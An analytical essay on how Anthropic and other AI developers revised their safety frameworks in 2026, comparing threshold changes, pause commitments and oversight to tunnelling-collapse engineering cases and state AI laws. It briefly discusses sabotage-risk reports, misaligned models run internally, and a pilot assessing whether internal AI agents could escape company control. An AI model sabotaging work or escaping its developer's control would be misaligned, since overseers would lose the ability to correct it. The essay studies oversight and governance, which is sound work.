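In May 2025, Anthropic still called its policy a "public commitment" that it would neither train nor release a model able to do catastrophic damage without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also publishes regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

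Besides the concern that pausing alone could leave less careful developers in the lead, Anthropic gave three main reasons. One was that its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. It had supported a long laboratory trial, but stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. In these cases Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty weakened its case for action by other companies and governments.

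Another reason was that governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. Finally, one company might not be able to meet the later requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic had left its own higher levels largely undefined. It says it could have defined them to make compliance easy, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

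Anthropic was close to one of its thresholds when it made the change. Two weeks earlier, it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the old policy's threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out and that its determination depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, the company would have had to identify the main risks from misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, while preparing to replace the rule.

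### How people received the change

Anyone who read the old wording literally can fairly say that Anthropic broke a firm promise. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would mean a large loss for the developer, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that situation became more likely.

The usual defence is that the policy always allowed revision and included a specific warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee who led the rewrite makes this defence in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post, but concedes that readers could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast" and holds Anthropic responsible for that impression.

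The post's author had been pushing for the change for about a year, since before any model needed ASL-3 safeguards, so the idea did not start with a worrying result from Opus 4.6. But the company might have adopted it more slowly if its models had stayed far from the thresholds.

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, first reacted rather negatively. On balance, however, its analysts thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. They noted that version 3.0 did not lower the existing safeguards. They valued the transparency of the roadmap and Risk Reports, though both still rely largely on the company's account of itself. They also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

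Withdrawing a promise openly is better than breaking it silently, because outsiders at least know which promise no longer applies. But Anthropic had other options, such as keeping the old promise for models already in training and applying the new policy only to later ones. Engineers do something similar when they finish the current stage of an excavation under the agreed limits and revise those limits before the next.

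After withdrawing the promise, Anthropic stated in version 3.1 that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. On 30 November 2026, it announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Under the old policy, outsiders could have compared such a pause with a stated requirement, but now the company decides when a pause begins and what is enough to end it.

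### Rewriting the thresholds themselves

Between February and July 2026, Anthropic also redefined its two most demanding thresholds. The table compares the wording in versions 3.0 and 3.4.

| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New weapons: what the model can do | Significantly help a threat actor, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing | Substitute for a scarce specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit |
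| New weapons: how bad the harm could be | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Automated research: what counts | A model could compress two years of progress into one | Anthropic observes or expects double the rate of progress, plausibly due in large part to automation, or models could replace all its researchers at competitive cost |
| Automated research: compared with what | Progress from 2018 to 2024 | Both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest extended rate seen without it |

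Anthropic changed its biological threshold on 26 May, in version 3.3, saying this would "better track the threat model of concern". The new threshold is stricter in one way, because a less extreme catastrophe now counts, but it is probably looser in another. A model that halved the work of a team that already had its specialists would have given significant help without replacing anyone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts replacement of experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that scenario. The changelog contains no estimate of how close any model was to either version of the threshold, so outsiders can't tell whether the change affected the result for a particular model.

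The research threshold changed at least twice. The first version could mean either that AI progress doubles or that researchers become twice as productive. On 2 April, in version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress, which is the harder condition to meet because doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double progress.

In version 3.4, in July, Anthropic decided that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they only kept progress from slowing. Suppose AI progress had been running at a factor of nine a year and would have slowed to a factor of three without AI tools, but stays at nine with them. By Anthropic's definition, the tools have doubled the rate of progress, because one year with them achieves what would take two years without them (3 × 3 = 9). Yet progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasoned that a steady rate gives grounds to expect that rate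 to continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement.

The change of baseline may matter more. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in August that the speed-up of 2025 had come from causes other than AI. If so, the 2025 rate can count as the fastest seen without AI's help, which raises the baseline. Suppose progress ran at 1 unit a year from 2018 to 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 2.4 in 2026. The latest rate is 2.4 times the old baseline but only 1.6 times the new one. The old wording was about what a model could do, so people could still have argued about how much of the 2.4 to credit to AI. Even so, a fixed historical period is harder to adjust than a comparison that requires a judgement about what caused each year's progress.

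Anthropic's models were very near the limit when it made the July revision. METR thought it plausible that they had crossed the revised threshold by 15 July, a week after the revision. In its public report that August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic added in the private version that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Mowshowitz reports that an unreleased model scored 62.8 percent on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, up from 54.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview.

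Four months after the revision, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold, using the provision about expected progress, which version 3.0 did not contain. This is good evidence that the revision was more than an excuse to escape the threshold, even though its timing looks bad. It doesn't show that the February wording would have given a later warning, and with a slower baseline that wording might have given an earlier one. Outsiders have little chance of determining which wording would have given the earlier warning because, as METR disclosed, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

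Version 3.4 seems to be the latest. On 12 November, Zinner found nothing on the policy page more recent than the August Risk Report.

### Smaller changes in both directions

A company that only ever loosened its rules would be easy to judge. Anthropic's changelog is more mixed.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Dropped protection against distillation, in which someone trains a copy on a model's answers, from the basic security standard | Looser |
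| October 2024 | Added a threshold for AI that significantly speeds up AI development | Stricter |
| April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company, request outside reviews of Risk Reports | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Guaranteed full Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance received them | Looser |
| July 2026 | Required public disclosure that a Risk Report has redactions | Stricter, though Anthropic was already doing this |

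The changes that tightened the policy mostly concern procedure and new thresholds, while several that loosened it removed a specific requirement on Anthropic. Counting the changes would hide this difference, since ending the promise to pause matters far more than a rule about disclosing redactions.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, graded models in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. In April 2025, the company replaced its four grades with two thresholds, high and critical. It also stopped tracking persuasion under the framework, saying it would handle that risk through other policies. Before the change, it had rated several models medium for persuasion, one grade below the level that would have barred their deployment.

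The same update added a provision allowing OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

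A provision written in advance, with conditions, is better than a concession improvised during a launch. But OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions are met, and the provision can only loosen its requirements. OpenAI also added the provision when it was near a limit, having said two months earlier that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. When it treated ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology that July, it applied the safeguards without invoking the provision.

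Google DeepMind moved from case-by-case decisions towards more specific commitments. In February 2025, it recommended a security level for each threshold, and in September it added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. But Google DeepMind warned in the February version that its adoption of these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, so the more detailed thresholds did not give outsiders much firmer promises.

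### What would the developer have said years ago?

Mowshowitz says he takes safety frameworks seriously but no longer literally. If a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, he would expect the developer to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result. He would also expect the developer to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed the threshold, even if it was technically below it. He thinks developers should honour a threshold even when they believe a case should not count, because people rushing to release a model will find reasons why it shouldn't.

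Under a stricter version of this argument, developers would have to apply the thresholds they would have set years ago, before they had a finished model waiting for release. People get used to gradual change, as the operators at Vajont did when they came to regard a fast-moving slope as controllable. In 2023, a model passing most quick tests of biological knowledge might have seemed reason enough to act, but by 2026 Anthropic regarded the same result as ambiguous.

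However, some of this change in attitude came from learning. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, gave good reason to rely less on question sets. Anthropic's first autonomy threshold was probably too low for the safeguards attached to it. Mowshowitz also accepts that developers must sometimes be able to relax a rule, because otherwise they would never set strict ones.

The earlier threshold therefore works best as a default. A developer that wants to depart from it should have to state what it has learned since, and explain why that information would have persuaded the people who set the threshold, when they did not yet know which model it would apply to.

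### A test for revisions

Four questions help to separate learning from excuse.

1. Did the developer change the limit before or after its models came near it? An early change can't be a reaction to an unwelcome result.
2. Does the new limit fit all the evidence, or only the reading that suits the developer? In Singapore, the team's revised model matched the movement of the wall but not the force in the struts.
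3. Could the review have made the limit stricter? If everyone knew beforehand that it would end in a relaxation, the result carries no information.
4. Who approved the change, and did the old limit stay in force until they had?

A correction to Anthropic's February Risk Report illustrates a good answer to the third question, because reassuring findings are more credible when they come from a review that can also embarrass the company. Anthropic found that its biological-weapons filters had been off on platforms where contractors chat with its models, a danger the report had not considered. It then raised its rating of the February risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

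Under the current version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, propose any changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Nobody outside the company's governance has to agree, and Anthropic may publish a new version as late as the day it takes effect.

The table applies the test to the autonomy checkpoint and the exclusion of insiders.

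| Question | Autonomy checkpoint, October 2024 | Insider exclusion, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the limit was near? | Probably. Models could do tasks of about half an hour, against a benchmark of two to eight hours | No. Anthropic released the first ASL-3 model eight days later |
| All the evidence? | Partly. The reasoning is plausible, but the changelog cites no test results | Doubtful. The argument leaves out a thief who publishes the weights |
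| Could it have become stricter? | Yes. The same review added a threshold for AI research | There is no sign of it. The update did nothing except widen an exclusion |
| Approval and the old limit? | No outside approval on record, and Anthropic had already replaced the named test tasks | No outside approval on record, and the old standard lapsed before it applied to any released model |

The checkpoint does clearly better than the insider exclusion, despite its weak fourth answer. The exclusion does badly on every question, but that does not prove it was wrong, since a company can make a sensible change in a bad way. The timing still needs an explanation. Anthropic had no need to change the standard that week if it could already stop sophisticated insiders, and if it could not, the old standard would have required it to delay the release or restrict the model.

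Mowshowitz wants a much higher bar for changing a rule in response to a pending event. One way to set that bar would be to apply any stricter limit at once, but a looser one only to models whose training has not yet begun. A developer that found an old limit mistaken would still have to apply it to one more model, which could mean some needless safeguards or a delay. Anthropic has made a milder commitment of this kind about its roadmap, but not about its thresholds. It says it will strive not to make a roadmap goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it, and it keeps an archive where readers can compare completed or changed goals with their original wording.

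## Who reads the warnings and who can stop the work

Anthropic can change a threshold without the agreement of anyone outside its governance, and the question of who decides also arises whenever a reading passes a limit. Suppose the instrument on the example wall shows 65 millimetres, 2 above the red trigger. A technician takes the reading and an engineer interprets it. Someone tells the site manager, who stops the dig until the extra props are in, and later someone decides that the crew can start again. The trigger is useless if one of these people never hears about the reading, or if a colleague with a deadline can overrule them.

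### Heathrow, October 1994

In the early hours of 21 October 1994, three tunnels began to collapse at Heathrow Airport, where crews were building an underground station for the Heathrow Express. The ground kept giving way for days and wrecked the buildings above, but nobody was hurt. New Civil Engineer's *Heathrow Express collapse* (2012) puts the cost of recovery at about £150 million. The original tunnelling contract was worth £60 million.

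The crews were using the New Austrian Tunnelling Method (NATM), which supports freshly dug ground with sprayed concrete. The concrete has to form a closed ring, so a weak floor can endanger the whole tunnel. BAA, the airport's owner, let the contractor certify the quality of its own work and only audited this arrangement. The table draws on two sources. *Heathrow failures highlight NATM (abuse?) misunderstandings* (Wallis, 1999) describes the criminal trial that followed, and an article in *Tunnels and Tunnelling* summarizes the findings of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

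| Party | Its job | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Balfour Beatty, the contractor | Build the tunnels and certify its own work | Managers pressed for faster digging, and some of the concrete was far too thin |
| Geoconsult, the tunnel designer | Interpret the readings and advise Balfour Beatty | It had one engineer on site, after proposing three staff |
| BAA's project team | Audit the contractor's self-certification | It relaxed audits that were already working badly |

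There had been signs of trouble since the summer. The ground above the central tunnel was first forecast to settle about 9 millimetres, but by August the ground under one building had sunk 18 millimetres. When workers inspected the tunnel floor, they found concrete 50 millimetres thick in places where it should have been 250 to 300. HSE found that instruments near the access shaft had shown continuing movement for some months. The tunnel began to close in faster about a month before the collapse, when Balfour Beatty started digging the platform tunnels alongside.

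Geoconsult's on-site engineer, Adrian Kattinger, was responsible for interpreting the readings. He warned Balfour Beatty about poor workmanship and its possible consequences. When a night-shift engineer asked in writing whether the day shift had agreed to end the floor repairs early, Kattinger wrote "NO!" The repairs stopped anyway, and crews were repairing the remaining section in October when the tunnels collapsed.

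Balfour Beatty had opened both platform tunnels at once to make up delays of 28 and 80 days. According to HSE, neither Geoconsult nor anyone else objected. Geoconsult said in its defence that it had no part in the decision, and that its staff were not invited to project meetings or sent the records. Both accounts may be true, in which case the managers decided how fast to dig without the person who interpreted the instruments.

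BAA's team saw some of the readings and was not alarmed. Its design manager told the court, "We did not spot the lead up to the collapse." At a progress meeting on the day of the collapse, nobody raised the settlement or the floor repairs.

The experts disagreed about how much warning the readings gave. Prosecution witnesses said the readings had pointed to a collapse one or two weeks ahead. Reinhard Rokahr, for Geoconsult, blamed an unforeseeable slide of a large block of clay. He pointed out that every reading, including the last, was well within the design's critical levels, and that higher readings in August had not led to a collapse. But a tunnel's movement can speed up while the total is still within a limit, so the critical levels may have been a poor test of whether the tunnel was safe. The jury convicted Geoconsult, which appealed. Balfour Beatty had pleaded guilty.

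On the last night, the shift started at 7 p.m., and workers went from place to place patching cracks as lumps of concrete fell from the lining. They were ordered to leave at about midnight, an hour before the tunnels began to collapse. HSE concluded that there had been warnings from an early stage but that people had not recognised them. HSE also considered it "inappropriate wholly to leave the control of risk to contractors".

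### Separating the roles

Other British projects using the method suspended work voluntarily after the collapse. HSE asked them not to resume until they could show that they had the risks under control, so in practice they had to convince an outsider first. HSE's *Safety of New Austrian Tunnelling Method (NATM) Tunnels* (1996), a general review that makes no findings about Heathrow, reports that HSE examined more than 30 proposals and that all except the smallest and simplest initially had significant deficiencies, even though each project had advisers of international standing.

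Singapore went further after the Nicoll Highway collapse. Chan, Poh and colleagues, in *Regulatory Requirements on Earth Retaining and Stabilising Structures & Tunnelling Works*, explain that public agencies such as LTA had previously reviewed the plans for temporary walls on their own projects. Contractors could normally start installing a wall as soon as they had submitted the plans. The reforms gave several of these roles to different people:

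- The Building and Construction Authority, a separate regulator, took over the approval of plans from the agencies.
- On complex excavations, the developer directly appoints the company that runs the instruments, so that it doesn't depend on the main contractor.
- Independent checkers, including a geotechnical specialist, review the design of any temporary wall for a dig more than 6 metres deep.
- Before digging to the next level or removing a strut, the builder needs approval from the wall's designer and from a supervising engineer who has assessed the readings.

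Work must stop if movement passes a "work suspension level", if any part of the structure exceeds its design level, or if the structure shows distress. It cannot resume until the engineers have made the site safe and reviewed the design. At Nicoll Highway, the buckled beams that staff saw at 8 a.m. would have been enough to require a stop, and so would the wall's movement. Under limits the authority set in 2009, the most lenient suspension level is 1 percent of the excavation's depth, or 300 millimetres for a 30-metre excavation. The inclinometer measured more than 400 millimetres on the afternoon of the collapse.

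The 2009 limits also show how to relax a rule properly. The team building an expressway had complained that the existing limit, 0.5 percent of the depth, was too strict for open sites. The authority convened an independent expert panel, which kept 0.5 percent near buildings and allowed more elsewhere, with additional inspection and checks. In 2004, by contrast, the project team relaxed its own alarm level.

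Chan and colleagues work for the authority whose success they describe. Their best figures concern bored tunnels, for which the authority introduced special permit conditions in 2008, including a duty to suspend work that is causing excessive movement. Incidents fell from more than one per kilometre of tunnel on the Circle Line to about 0.25 on a later line, though improvements in experience and equipment may explain part of the fall. The conditions also did not prevent three large sinkholes on one project in the winter of 2016–17. The operator of the tunnelling machine had continued after detecting that it was removing far too much ground.

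O'Brien and colleagues recommend verification points, which are a narrower check than Singapore's. Builders in Singapore need approval for every stage, while a team using verification points needs the independent checker's agreement only to relax the design. If the checker disagrees, the project may lose money, but the cautious design stays in place, so the disagreement doesn't make the excavation less safe.

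### Who decides at Anthropic

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the company's specialists assess a model's risks and draft the Risk Report. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the report after that decision. They must approve it only if a major part of the case for going ahead is that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

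The Responsible Scaling Officer is an Anthropic employee who also interprets the policy and receives reports of breaches. Singapore's rules divide comparable jobs among the builder, a supervising engineer, outside checkers and a regulator. Anthropic's board could presumably overrule the two executives through its ordinary powers, but in most cases the policy doesn't require the board's approval before work continues.

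Anthropic must obtain a full outside review if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the automated-research threshold. The trust can request a review in other cases.

The first condition has become hard to apply. Anthropic's determination in November, which Zinner reported, was about the company's expected progress, not any current model. Read literally, the policy may therefore not require an outside review yet, although the company says it has reached the stage it designed the requirement for.

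Even a compulsory review comes after the executives have decided. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust getting it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may require this later.

The reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons. At least 200 employees also see the complete report, and they can object if they think the public version is misleading. Staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously, either to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to an executive who does not report to that officer. They can take complaints about the officer to a board member. The board gets a summary every quarter and is told promptly about any confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk. Anthropic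 may tell the public about such a breach but does not have to.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its own procedures. The check does not cover whether the decisions were right, and the policy does not commit Anthropic to publishing the results.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework was similar in outline. A group of OpenAI staff reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, the company's leaders decided, and a committee of the board oversaw them. Under Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, the company's own governance bodies judged whether the safety case for a release was good enough. None of the three companies gave an outsider a vote.

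### Outside reviews and delays in 2026

METR carried out several outside reviews of Anthropic in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had sent METR a revised version by then, and METR expected the same changes in the public version. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the February Risk Report's section on automated research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, and again expected Anthropic to revise the text. On a building site with a verification point, that finding would have halted any relaxation of the design, but nothing in Anthropic's policy made it a reason to restrict a model.

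Anthropic has also had a lot of control over what reviewers may publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and their conclusions did not change. In the November investigation of automated research, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, despite the redactions.

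Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not requested a review of the August Risk Report. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway, so the trust's inaction probably mattered little this time. But METR's review was a voluntary arrangement, which the company can end.

Other developers have also given outsiders access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of whether AI agents they used internally could escape the companies' control.

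Since the autumn, Anthropic has moved from occasional reviews to evaluators who work inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can watch models during training, follow decisions about them, talk to staff and report incidents. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team began working with such access in October. This could solve one of the problems at Heathrow, where the designer's staff did not attend the meetings. But Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

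Besides delaying pretraining by six weeks, Anthropic held work back twice more in the autumn, according to its chief executive, Amodei. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the company paused general releases because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. It also limited its own staff's use of one model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson describes the six weeks as a delay to the release, but Lotz's account fits Amodei's words better. These delays are good evidence that insiders can stop work even when doing so sets the company back. As far as Amodei's account shows, no outsider had the power to require them.

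It is harder to find out whether Anthropic's managers have ever overruled staff who wanted to stop, because complaints can stay between the staff, the executives and the board. Kattinger's handwritten "NO!" became public only because prosecutors took two companies to court.

### An outside power to stop

Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether developers' safety arguments are adequate. Amodei has suggested that new legislation could let a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, decide when a pause is warranted. The engineering cases give some support to outside judgment. At both Heathrow and Nicoll Highway, the people who could have stopped the work were under pressure to finish it, and they discounted warnings from people who were not under that pressure.

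A reviewer can notice a gap in an argument without understanding the model better than its developer does. HSE found deficiencies that internationally respected advisers had missed or accepted, and METR found that a report's evidence did not support its conclusion. Some may object that outsiders know too little, and the evidence can be hard to interpret even with close access. BAA's own team missed the signs at Heathrow, and experts still disagreed about the cause more than four years later. METR spent months on automated research at Anthropic, with extensive confidential data, and still found much of the evidence ambiguous.

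Speed is a more serious problem. METR published its view of the 15 July models on 5 November, 113 days later. At the October growth rate, time horizons increase by more than 80 percent over that period. On the last night at Heathrow, only people in the tunnels could have acted quickly enough. In a close race, a developer that stops by mistake also loses significant ground to its competitors.

Outsiders can lose their independence too. During the Heathrow trial, the defence discovered that HSE's leading inspector had directed much of the main prosecution expert's report and written some of it, and the prosecution had to withdraw the report. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay its evaluator, Accenture. Anthropic acknowledges that pooled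 or government funding would be better.

Most of these objections are weaker if different people control stopping and restarting. Stopping has to be fast and often requires little analysis, as with the buckled beams in Singapore. A developer could let a few named safety staff and embedded evaluators suspend the use of a model immediately. Restarting is slower and needs a careful argument, so an independent checker's agreement would be most useful there. The developer's executives could still stop work at any time, but they could not end a suspension alone.

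Such a rule would need a deadline, or an overworked evaluator could hold up a company indefinitely. Anthropic's present timetables do not fit together well, because it waits 14 days before using a new model for research but gives outside reviewers 30 days to comment on a Risk Report. Embedded evaluators could start during training and might answer within the 14 days. If they did not, an ordinary suspension could lapse, but a suspension on an irreversible step, such as publishing a model's weights, should probably continue until they answered.

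## Competition, contracts and law as reasons to keep a commitment

People with the power to stop work also need a reason to use it, because stopping is expensive. When the example wall reaches its red trigger at 63 millimetres, the digging stops, someone has to pay for more steel, and the building may open late. If the people who bear these costs also decide whether the reading is accurate, they have a motive to blame the instrument.

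### Who pays for the extra props

O'Brien and colleagues list contracts first among the reasons engineers so seldom use the observational method. Many construction contracts fix prices before work starts. Under a bill of quantities, the client pays a set rate for each item the contractor installs. Suppose the lowest level of props in a basement is worth £600,000. If the readings show that the props are unnecessary, a contractor who leaves them out loses £600,000 of work and has also paid for the analysis that made the saving possible.

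Under a lump sum contract, the client pays one price for the whole job. The contractor could keep the £600,000, but the client would take on some extra risk of damage and get nothing in return, so the client has little reason to approve the change. The contractor also usually pays for any steel it left out of its price, so every red reading costs it money.

A value-engineering clause changes this by letting either party propose a change and share the benefit. For example, if leaving out the props saves £500,000 after paying £100,000 for the extra design and monitoring, an even split gives each side £250,000. The contract sets each party's share in advance, according to how much risk that party takes. The client can reject a proposal but has to give reasons, and the contractor can then try again. On the Limehouse Link, the parties added such a clause well after construction had started, because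 the original contract made design changes too difficult. Two widely used families of standard contracts, FIDIC and NEC, now include one.

Such a clause rewards people for relaxing a design, but not for obeying a trigger. A contractor who gets half of any saving but pays the full cost of putting props back has a good reason to dismiss a red reading. Sharing that cost in the same proportion would give the contractor less reason to do so. O'Brien and colleagues say alliances, in which the parties share risks and commercial interests, may be the best contracts for the method.

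An AI developer has no client to share the cost of a delay. It loses revenue and may fall behind its rivals, while everyone, including those rivals, benefits from the lower risk. Anthropic gave this collective-action problem as a main reason for dropping its promise to pause.

### Anthropic's argument, premise by premise

Anthropic sets out the argument in the introduction to its current policy. In outline:

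1. The total risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what all the leading developers do.
2. If one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.
3. The developer that paused loses its ability to do safety research and to benefit the public.

An unconditional promise to pause could therefore make the world less safe. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

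The first premise is true, but a pause can still reduce the risk. If three developers each independently create a 2 percent chance of catastrophe in a year, the total chance is about 5.9 percent. If one pauses and the others carry on as before, the total falls to about 4 percent. The pause raises the total only if it pushes the other two above about 3 percent each.

The premise also matters more for some dangers than for others. Withdrawing one model does little to stop a terrorist who can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model. But a company that runs a misaligned model internally adds a danger of its own, whatever its rivals do.

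The second premise determines whether rivals would become that much more dangerous. They would gain customers, money and staff from the company that paused, but a developer has less reason to rush once its closest competitor has stopped. The least careful developer takes the lead only if it was already second, and a short pause may not change the order. Anthropic evidently considered its own delay to pretraining acceptable.

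The third premise also depends on how long the company stops training. At first it can keep studying its existing models, and it loses mainly the research that needs newer ones. After a year or two without new products, it might not have the money for either kind of research.

The argument leaves out a benefit of pausing. According to GovAI, a pause would credibly signal that the company takes the risks seriously, and could prompt the action needed to solve the collective-action problem. A report that calls the risk unacceptably high but justifies releasing the model anyway would not get the same reaction. GovAI also argues that a company that believes the collective-action problem exists should push harder for regulation. Amodei has since called for legislation.

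The older policy was also more conditional than the argument suggests. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened this exception. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold without equivalent ones, or was about to, provided Anthropic also made the case for regulation to the US government.

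So the old policy already covered the situation that worries Anthropic. GovAI responds that using the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk, even when they added a lot. The thresholds created a similar temptation, because declaring that a model had crossed one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

These are real problems, but the rewrite also changed the starting point. As GovAI explains, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals were careless. Now it starts from weaker ones and adds stronger ones if rivals do too or if it has a clear lead, so the weaker commitment applies when evidence about rivals is missing. In engineering terms, Anthropic has moved from the cautious start to the bold one. The collective-action argument supports having an exception, but gives much less support to changing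 the default.

### What a withdrawn promise does to the next one

Anthropic hoped its first policy would start a "race to the top", in which rivals copied each other's safeguards. This partly worked, since GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks. Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

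The loss of trust matters because a rival's choice may depend on what it expects Anthropic to do. Suppose that, compared with carrying on, a rival gains 3 points if both companies delay and loses 6 if it delays alone. If it thinks there is an 80 percent chance that Anthropic will keep its word, delaying is worth 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points, so it delays. At 50 percent, delaying is worth −1.5 points, so it carries on.

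A more modest promise may be easier to believe, which is part of the case for the rewrite. But people who saw Anthropic drop one promise as it became hard to keep will reasonably ask whether the next will last longer. The company can rebuild trust mainly by keeping a promise when doing so is difficult.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy contains its two conditional promises to delay and a third promise that may not involve a delay. The table shows what evidence each promise would need. As before, a "highly capable" model is one past the automated-research threshold.

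| Situation | Evidence Anthropic would need | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Its competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
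| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better, and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

The evidence for the first situation would have to cover rivals' secret, unreleased models and show a clear gap, which is unlikely in such a close race. This promise probably does not apply, even though Anthropic has now met its research threshold.

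In the second situation, one careless or secretive competitor is enough to cancel the promise. Suppose Anthropic has four competitors, all of them careful, and an independent 70 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each. It would have strong evidence about all four only 24 percent of the time. Published outside reviews of all the major developers would make this promise much more likely to apply.

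The third situation should be the easiest to recognise. If a rival published a filter that stopped twice as many jailbreaks at the same cost, Anthropic could test one like it. But the promise covering this situation is the weakest, because the company can keep releasing models while it tries to catch up.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. If its case for going ahead rests partly on rivals posing similar risks, it must also publish an analysis comparing its models and safeguards with theirs and say what it has done to encourage regulation, which at least gives outsiders something to check.

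### What the law requires

Laws can solve part of the problem by imposing the same duty on every competitor. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, places its fullest duties on companies that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds, which safeguards they apply and how they protect their models' weights. The law lets each company choose its own thresholds.

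SB 53 also requires the company to follow its published framework, so breaking a voluntary promise in that document can violate state law. The company may still amend the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies must also give employees a way to anonymously report catastrophic risks and certain breaches, as the law firm O’Melveny explains.

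New York's RAISE Act, as amended after passage, closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California normally allows 15 days. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it sets out one way to comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Its safety chapter requires more of a framework than either state law does. Companies that sign it must define levels of risk, estimate when their models will reach the next level, and include a safety margin. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. These requirements resemble the forecast, the trigger, and the distance between the trigger and the limit in monitored engineering design.

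| | Must the company follow its framework? | Can it change the framework? | Maximum penalty |
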